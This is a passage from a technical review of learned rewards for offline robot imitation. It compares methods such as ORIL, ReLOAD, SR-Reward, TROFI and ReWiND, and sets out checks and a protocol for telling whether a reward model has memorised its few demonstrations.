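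Dong and colleagues trained policies online from scratch on nine simulated arm tasks, using camera images, two demonstrations per task and no logs. The nearest-state reward had a success rate of zero on every task. The transport reward averaged 44%, TemporalOT 50%, and the segment reward 46%, or 49% with the rewards smoothed over time. A true reward given only for success averaged 21%, because an untrained policy rarely succeeds by chance.

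The standing-still episode on the line suggests that the nearest-state reward fails because it never requires the robot to visit the rest of the demonstration, so an arm that waits at the start can collect a high reward forever. This explanation seems more exact than the lack of time order, which Dong and colleagues blame, because transport also ignores order and learned most of the tasks about as well as segment matching did. Offline, the policy stays near logged actions, so the arm moves if it moves in most logged episodes. Logs with many idle arms could well cause the same failure, and ORIL's logs are mixtures in which idling is quite possible.

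### How ORIL compares

ORIL has been run on the same nine datasets at least three times, with very different results. Dong and colleagues collected one set of ORIL scores from earlier papers, along with scores for SQIL (the flat reward), UDS (true rewards on the demonstrations and the minimum reward on the logs) and CLUE. CLUE compresses states and actions into short codes and gives higher rewards to codes closer to the demonstrations' average. Luo and colleagues ran ORIL themselves with IQL. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) also ran it in *TROFI*, using demonstrations from separate expert datasets.

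| Method and source of the scores | Total | Hopper, medium-expert | Walker, medium-expert | Half-cheetah, medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL, collected | 367 | 14 | 19 | 7 |
| ORIL, collected | 434 | 25 | 12 | 49 |
| UDS, collected | 495 | 54 | 108 | 63 |
| CLUE, collected | 715 | 97 | 109 | 90 |
| ORIL, run by Luo and colleagues | 589 | 30 | 111 | 88 |
| ORIL, run by Sestini and colleagues | 661 | 82 | 88 | 82 |
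| Segments, run by Dong and colleagues | 709 | 108 | 110 | 91 |

ORIL's collected scores are much lower than those of any distance reward, but the scores come from different sources and set-ups. ORIL's score varies by 227 points across its three rows, more than the gap between its best run and segment matching. CLUE's score is not comparable either because, as Dong and colleagues point out, CLUE used demonstrations from a fully trained expert on every dataset, needed more than one demonstration, and had a setting tuned for each dataset.

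Luo and colleagues made the fairest comparison, using the same learner and the same single demonstration for each method. Transport scored 686 and ORIL scored 589. With ten demonstrations, ORIL scored 618, still less than transport with one. UDS scored only 28 points more than cloning, which fits the earlier finding that IQL with uninformative rewards does little more than clone.

ORIL's collapse on medium-expert hopper and walker data is surprising because half of that data is expert behaviour. False negatives are a plausible cause, since training strongly pushes a reward model to memorise the demonstrations when so many of the logs are good. Sestini and colleagues also ran ORIL on entirely expert data, where this pressure is even stronger. ORIL scored 32 on the hopper and 19 on the half-cheetah, while cloning scored 112 and 105. They attribute the low scores to the discriminator's failure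 to separate good episodes from bad ones when all have similar returns.

This remains a hypothesis. In the run by Luo and colleagues, ORIL did well on the walker and half-cheetah with the same half-and-half mixture, so false negatives alone can't cause the collapse. A reward of 0 on all the logs wouldn't necessarily cause it either, since a policy that merely cloned expert data would do well. The critic must also have pushed the policy away from that data. The obvious check would be the average reward that ORIL gave to the expert half of the logs, but none of the three comparisons reports it.

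### Novelty, visit counts and rankings

Distance isn't the only way to avoid using the logs as negative examples. ReLOAD, by Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, g, learns to reproduce f's output on pairs of successive demonstration states (s, s′), and on nothing else. The reward is

r(s, s′) = −‖f(s, s′) − g(s, s′)‖².

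The error is small on transitions like the expert's, where g has learned to match f, and usually large on unfamiliar ones. Training does not use the logs, so good logs cannot act as negative examples.

The reward still depends on how g generalises. If g matched f everywhere, all transitions would get the same reward, and if it matched f only at the exact training points, even good logs would get a low reward. Chaudhary and Behera train g for just 100 updates on batches of 64, or about six passes over a demonstration of 1,000 steps. This short training may be part of why the method works. They also prove that the average error is larger on the logs than on expert behaviour, but they assume that the error is larger on some of the unfamiliar transitions, which is most of what they need to prove.

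With one demonstration and IQL, ReLOAD totalled 733 on the nine walking datasets, against 692 for the true reward. It also beat the true reward on the mazes, by 425 to 391. The results of Dong and colleagues suggest caution about these comparisons, because segment matching also equalled the true reward with IQL but no longer did so with a stronger learner. ReLOAD's 733 is below all four tuned ReBRAC scores for distance rewards.

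Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, reward state–action pairs that the expert visits often. They train a network M to satisfy

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ M(s′, a′) ],

where φ(s, a) is a list of features of the state and action. M is therefore a running total of the features that the expert goes on to meet, with later ones counting for less. It obeys the same kind of equation as a critic. The reward is the length of the vector M(s, a), which earlier work had linked to how often a state is visited.

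Such a network can give high values to states outside the demonstrations if it is trained on demonstrations alone. Azad and colleagues therefore add random noise to demonstration states and actions, and train the network to give each noisy pair a reward that decreases with its distance from the original. This restores a distance-based reward, but only near the demonstrations. Farther away, the reward may still be too high, so they advise against using it online. Mixed logs would pose a similar risk, since failed episodes can end up far from any demonstration.

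Their main experiments avoid that risk by training policies on the demonstrations, without poor logs. The table gives scores with SparseQL, an offline algorithm related to IQL. Each of the first two rows is an average over four tasks. The simulated arm data has no true rewards.

| Tasks | Cloning | True reward | SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 93 | 97 | 93 |
| Robot hand | 97 | 85 | 104 |
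| Arm: pick up a cube | 92 | – | 97 |
| Arm: stack cubes | 51 | – | 71 |
| Arm: turn a tap | 20 | – | 52 |

SR-Reward helped most on the two hardest arm tasks. For each training run, the researchers kept the policy that scored best in test episodes, which requires some measure of success. They also tried between 10 and 500 demonstrations on the walking and hand tasks. Scores fell with fewer demonstrations, but they also fell with the true reward, so much of the drop may be due to the policy's own need for data.

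TROFI asks for a different kind of help. Someone ranks a few logged episodes from worst to best, and a network learns a reward that reproduces the ranking. For a pair in which episode j ranks above episode i, and with G for an episode's total predicted reward, the loss is

−log( exp(G_j) / (exp(G_i) + exp(G_j)) ).

If the network predicts total rewards of 2 for the better episode and 1 for the worse, the loss is 0.31. If it swaps them, the loss is 1.31. Training compares matching pieces of episodes instead of whole ones, so a few rankings give many pairs. A good episode counts against the behaviour it shows only if the ranker places that episode below another, and unranked logs have no training target.

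Sestini and colleagues ranked episodes by their true returns to simulate the ranker. On the nine walking datasets, TROFI's scores add up to 700, against 661 for ORIL, 675 for the true reward and 310 for cloning. The lead over ORIL depends on tuning, because they tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% and all of the episodes and reported the best result for each dataset. When the same share is used for all nine datasets, TROFI's total is between 649 and 671, about the same as ORIL's. Its advantage is much clearer on the purely expert data, where it scored 111 on the hopper and 96 on the half-cheetah while ORIL collapsed. Ranking 5% of the episodes, which was only ten episodes for one hopper dataset, did nearly as well as ranking all of them.

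### Progress rewards and manufactured failures

For camera images, recent work mostly measures similarity with large pretrained networks. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) passes each video frame through a frozen image network and the written instruction through a frozen language network. A small network then uses their outputs to predict *progress*, the fraction of the task completed so far. The target for frame t is t/T in a successful video of T frames, and 0 in a video that doesn't match the instruction. These targets need no human labelling beyond the instruction.

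Zhang and colleagues worry about the opposite of ORIL's error. A model trained only on successes may overfit to them and give high rewards to failures, because it was never trained to predict a fall in progress. They therefore create failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. In a 100-frame video of a hand picking up a cup, for example, they might stop at frame 60 and add the previous 20 frames in reverse order. The hand then seems to grasp the cup and drop it, and the progress target rises to 0.60 before falling to 0.40. Each demonstration can produce many such failures, and none of them is a mislabelled success, as failures taken from logs can be.

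Rewinding can only produce failures that look like success in reverse, so it can't show a hand missing the cup or knocking it off the table. Another problem is that a model given each frame's position can predict 0.8 at frame 80 without using the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark only the first frame's position.

ReWiND used about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus a selection from a public collection of robot videos (some 356,000 episodes). It improved on other methods by 23 to 74% on the paper's measures of reward quality. Policies trained with it did twice as well as the alternatives in simulation, and it improved a pretrained two-armed robot's performance fivefold. But the offline stage labelled only the demonstrations, and the policies then practised new tasks online with a person signalling success. These results therefore don't show how well the model would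 label a large set of mixed logs.

Several later models extend the idea. *Robometer* (2026) adds comparisons between whole episodes to progress prediction. RoboReward, one of its baselines, gives each episode a score from 1 to 5 without tracking progress within it, so it serves mainly as a reward at the end. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes other ways to get negative examples, such as pairing a video with the wrong instruction, and notes that most of these models still rely on labels, comparisons, failures or constructed negatives. By October 2026, *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) was using ReWiND and Robometer as baselines, and it counts Robometer's preference and success signals as extra supervision.

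These models are difficult to compare with each other or with ORIL. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that putting frames in the right order, detecting success and training a good policy test different properties. A model can order the frames of a successful video perfectly and still reward a failed grasp. For a laboratory with three demonstrations and a store of logs, the policy training test matters most, and it also takes the most resources to run.

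## How can one tell that a reward model has memorised its demonstrations?

Testing a reward model by training and running a policy takes a lot of effort, and a good return doesn't show that the model generalises. Looking at the model's scores directly is easier. It requires either a demonstration that the model didn't train on or some logged episodes that a person has watched, and every such check misses some errors.

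### Why a low loss proves little

The training loss is misleading because it is lower for the memorising model than for the ideal one (0 versus 0.53 in the Cheetah Run example).

Validation loss can miss memorisation. It is measured on held-out data, but with the same artificial labels as in training, 1 for demonstrations and 0 for logs. If the held-out states are chosen at random, nearby states from the same episodes stay in training, and a model that recognises the episode gets a low loss. If all three demonstrations are used for training and only logs are held out, the memorising model gets a validation loss of 0, while the ideal model gets 0.35 because it gives high scores to good logs, which are labelled 0.

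Holding out a whole demonstration as well makes the loss sensitive to memorisation, but the loss is still hard to interpret. A model that relies on the lamp in the demonstrations can reach 0, a lower loss than the ideal model's. A model that gives 0.01 to good states and 0.0001 to all others ranks them correctly, but its loss is 4.61, higher than the 1.39 of a model that has learned nothing and gives 0.5 to everything. Konyushkova and colleagues decided against validation loss because the artificial labels bias it.

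### Four checks on the scores

The table shows the expected result of each check. The last column describes a model that has learned the task, except that false negatives lower its scores.

| Check | Memorisation | Irrelevant cue shared by all demonstrations | False negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstration against training ones | Training ones high, held-out one low | Both high | Both somewhat below 1, no gap |
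| First ten states of each episode | Training demonstrations high, held-out one and logs low | All demonstrations high, logs low | Demonstrations and logs alike |
| Average score of each log | Nearly all close to 0 | High only where the cue is present | Good logs too low, but above bad ones |
| Hand-labelled logs | Good and bad steps poorly separated | Errors follow the cue | Right order, scores too low |

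The plainest sign of memorisation is a gap between the reward model's scores for training demonstrations and its scores for held-out ones. Żołna and colleagues found such a gap with GAIL but not with TRAIL. Tracking both scores during training also makes it possible to stop before a gap appears.

A model that gives 1 to every state shows no gap, so the check also needs behaviour that deserves a low score. Xu and Denil used held-out failures. Someone without known failures can use logs instead. For this kind of unlabelled data, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, propose the *proxy AUC*. It is the fraction of all pairs of one held-out positive and one unlabelled example in which the positive scores higher, with ties counting half. They prove that, of two classifiers, the one with the higher expected proxy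 AUC is better at ranking true positives above true negatives. The measure needs no estimate of η. It uses the same artificial labels as the validation loss, but depends only on the order of the scores.

In Cheetah Run, a new demonstration should score higher than a bad log every time and higher than a good log half the time. Bad logs make up 0.808 of the total and good logs 0.192, so a perfect model would score the demonstration higher in 0.808 + 0.192/2 = 0.90 of comparisons. A memorising model that can't tell new episodes apart would do so in about 0.5. A value close to 1 is suspicious, because it means the demonstration scores higher than even the good logs. The model may be using a cue that distinguishes demonstrations from logs, or the comparison may include logs from reward training, which has pushed their scores down.

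A reward model can rank examples well and still classify them badly, so its average scores need checking too. On one image task, the models that proxy AUC selected for one algorithm had a true AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of 50%, apparently because they put every image on the same side of the cut-off.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* uses an earlier version of the held-out test. It measures how often the discriminator misclassifies unseen expert play as the policy's, and takes an error rate above 50% as a sign of overfitting. That threshold suits a policy that may come to play like the expert, but not fixed logs, most of which are bad. The test also didn't fully predict how well the policies played. In Enduro, the discriminator overfitted less with the compact encoding than with a larger dataset, but the larger dataset helped the policy more.

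**The first ten states.** Żołna and colleagues compare the scores of early states during training to decide when to switch on TRAIL's reversed loss. The same comparison works on a finished model, and is much more useful with a held-out demonstration. If the model has memorised individual demonstrations, only those it trained on will score high in their early states, whereas if it has learned a feature that the demonstrations share, such as the lamp, the held-out one will score high too.

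The number of states isn't critical, since TRAIL worked well on two arm tasks with 1 to 20 early frames and gradually got worse with more. If a model was trained with TRAIL, passing this check is only weak evidence that it hasn't memorised its demonstrations, because the loss pushed the early scores together. The check also has the same limits as TRAIL. It misses later cues, and it gives a false alarm if the starting position affects the chance of success.

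One check, which takes a few minutes, is to plot the reward model's average score for each log. In Cheetah Run, about a fifth of the logs should have clearly higher averages than the rest. If nearly all the averages are close to 0, the model has either memorised the demonstrations or found a cue that the logs lack, and the plot can't distinguish between the two.

Comparing the model's scores on logs it trained on with its scores on logs it didn't requires no extra demonstrations. A random split gives both halves nearly the same mixture of behaviour. If the model gives 0.84 to the 29 good logs in the unused half and 0 to all other logs, the average score is 0.16 in the unused half and 0 in the training half. This gap shows that the model has fitted its false negatives. The absence of a gap is reassuring only if some logs score high.

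The highest-scoring logs can still be the wrong ones. Someone should watch the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring logs, which takes about seven minutes for the 20-second arm episodes. If the top ten share a background and little else, the model is using the background as a cue. With PU learning, the share of high scores is a poor guide because the loss pulls it towards η.

### Choosing a model with hand-labelled episodes

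Labels from a person remove the need for artificial ones. Konyushkova and colleagues tested this on their four arm tasks, with a true label for every step of 89 logged episodes for Box, 101 for Insertion, 76 for Slide and 59 for Stack Banana. They used these labelled episodes to choose among reward models that differed in regularisation, learning rate, batch size and, for time-guided labels, the value of t₀.

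They first tried accuracy, the share of steps that the model classifies correctly, and recall, the share of good steps that it finds. Both failed because good steps are rare. Suppose that 25 of 100 labelled episodes succeed at step 200 and end 20 steps later, while the other 75 fail and last 400 steps each. Only 500 of the 35,500 steps are good, so a model that gives every step a 0 is 98.6% accurate.

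A useful model might find 400 of the 500 good steps and wrongly mark 600 bad steps as good. Its *precision*, the share of the steps marked good that really are good, is 400 out of 1,000. The *F-score* combines precision P and recall C as 2PC/(P + C).

| Reward model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 98.6% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| 1 everywhere | 1.4% | 100% | 1.4% | 0.03 |
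| Useful model | 98.0% | 80% | 40% | 0.53 |

By accuracy the useful model loses to the all-zero one, and by recall it loses to the all-one model.

Konyushkova and colleagues therefore used precision, the F-score and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs. All three correlated with the return of the policy trained on the reward model, but it was hard to predict which model would give the best policy. Very high values reliably went with good policies, but low values were less informative. Some low-scoring ORIL reward models on Insertion still led to useful policies, probably because CRR tolerates imperfect rewards.

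The area under the curve seems to suit ORIL best of the three measures. False negatives can push the scores of all good steps below one half without changing the order of the scores, which reduces recall to zero at the usual cut-off but leaves the area unchanged.

Labelling every step of 59 to 101 episodes is a lot of work for someone who has three demonstrations, and they could use those labels to train the reward model instead of testing it. Marking whole episodes as good or bad is probably enough for a first check.

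### Controls for a policy result

A policy's return is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the returns of policies trained on the same data with other signals. Cloning the demonstrations, and separately all the data, shows how well a policy can do by copying recorded actions without any reward. Training with an all-zero reward shows how well the offline algorithm does on its own, including any benefit from pessimism. The flat reward adds information about which episodes are demonstrations. If a policy trained on the learned reward beats all of these, the reward model has probably generalised something from the demonstrations to the logs. Where there is a true reward, training on it shows how much room for improvement is left.

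ORIL's experiments on the arm include all of these controls except the all-zero reward. In the TRAIL experiments, Żołna and colleagues ran an online version of the flat reward, which gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame. An agent trained with this reward reached about half of TRAIL's return on plain lifting and learned almost nothing with two extra blocks on the table.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) show why the all-zero control matters in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained policies on D4RL data with AWR, an algorithm that copies logged actions with weights based on the rewards, and proved that it reduces to plain behavioural cloning when all rewards are zero. The table gives average returns over three training runs. For the third column, they replaced the reward at every step with the dataset's average reward.

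| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Ball in a small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Ball in a medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

On the half-cheetah data, a reward model with no information could reach 93% of the return from true rewards. The maze data records a ball travelling to random places, so cloning it doesn't lead to any particular goal, and the reward has to supply one. Shin and colleagues found only five of the 17 datasets in their comparison suitable for judging learned rewards.

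### Expert, random and graded logs

The choice of logs can also determine which method looks best. *Value from Observations* (Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of logs for four simulated walking robots. The first kind mixes expert episodes with episodes of random actions, in steps from 1,000 random episodes to 1,000 expert ones. The second kind comes from policies cloned from 1, 2, 5 and so on up to 1,000 demonstrations, with 1,000 episodes recorded from each policy. These ten sets of logs are graded in quality, and most have no clear group of expert episodes. In both cases the demonstrations had no actions.

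SMODICE trains a discriminator to separate demonstration states from logged ones and uses it to learn a value function, which determines how strongly to copy each logged action. On the expert-and-random logs, it achieved a much higher return than the data's average, especially when expert episodes were few. DILO, a related method based on a value function, reached expert performance in most cases with only 200 expert episodes in the logs. On the graded logs, both methods rarely did better than the policy that produced the data.

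Bloesch and colleagues argue that the expert-and-random mixture reduces imitation to filtering, because the two groups of states barely overlap. A discriminator that detected only whether the robot was upright might do well on this mixture. It would also pass a held-out check against those logs, so such checks are of little use unless the logs include some mediocre behaviour.

Not every discriminator does well on the expert-and-random logs, though. Bloesch and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one with rewards from a discriminator trained on ORIL's loss and one with the flat reward, and both did worse than cloning on these logs. On the graded logs for the ant and the half-cheetah, both came close to AWR trained with the true rewards. The ranking of the methods reversed between the two kinds of log, so a result on one is a poor guide to the other.

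The flat reward was a strong control. It did about as well as the discriminator's reward on the ant and the half-cheetah, but worse on the walker. On simulated arm tasks with human demonstrations, the flat reward improved on most of the data, while the discriminator's reward didn't.

The graded logs seem closer to what a robot produces as it learns. In a further test, the flat-reward version trained on its own new episodes for 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes each. On the hopper, it levelled off at a return between 1,500 and 2,000, roughly the return at which it had stopped outperforming the graded data.

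### A protocol for three demonstrations

With three demonstrations and 297 logs, as in Cheetah Run, leave-one-out training makes all four checks possible without giving up any data for good.

1. Divide the logs at random into three groups of 99. Train three reward models, each without one demonstration and one group of logs.
2. Rank each left-out demonstration by its average score among the 99 logs that the same model didn't see. About 19 of these should be good, so the demonstration should land in roughly the top fifth.
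3. Repeat the ranking with only the first ten states. Now the demonstrations should land anywhere. If all three are near the top, look for a cue.
4. Compare each model's average score on its 198 training logs with its average on the other 99.
5. Watch 50 random logs and mark the good ones, of which there should be about ten. Check that they outrank the rest, using for each log the model that didn't train on it. Then watch the highest-scoring logs.
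6. Train policies on the learned reward, the flat reward and the all-zero reward, clone the demonstrations and the full data, and compare all five policies on the robot.

A model that had learned nothing transferable would put a left-out demonstration in the top fifth one time in five. If the three results were independent, all three would land there by luck only once in 125. They aren't quite independent, because any two of the models share a demonstration and a third of the logs, but three such results are still fairly good evidence of transferable learning. Three first places would be suspicious, though, because a typical good episode would beat 19 other good ones only one time in 20. They would suggest either a cue or demonstrations that are better than anything in the logs.

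Trying many settings weakens the evidence. If someone tests 50 useless settings, the chance that at least one passes step 2 by luck is about a third. So it is better to choose the settings with steps 2 to 4 and keep the hand-labelled logs for a single test at the end.

With one demonstration, as in Fish Swim, step 2 is impossible, since leaving it out leaves nothing to train on. Cutting the episode in two doesn't help, because both parts have the same lighting, operator and starting position. The comparison between training logs and other logs still works, and so does hand-labelling. In Fish Swim, 39 of the 199 logs are good, so watching 50 should turn up about ten good ones. These can stand in for held-out demonstrations if they stay out of reward training.

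If those ten score low, the model has failed, but one cannot tell whether it memorised the demonstration or picked up a cue. Any detail of a single episode might be a chance feature of that recording or a consistent feature of how the demonstrator works, and finding out which requires a second demonstration.
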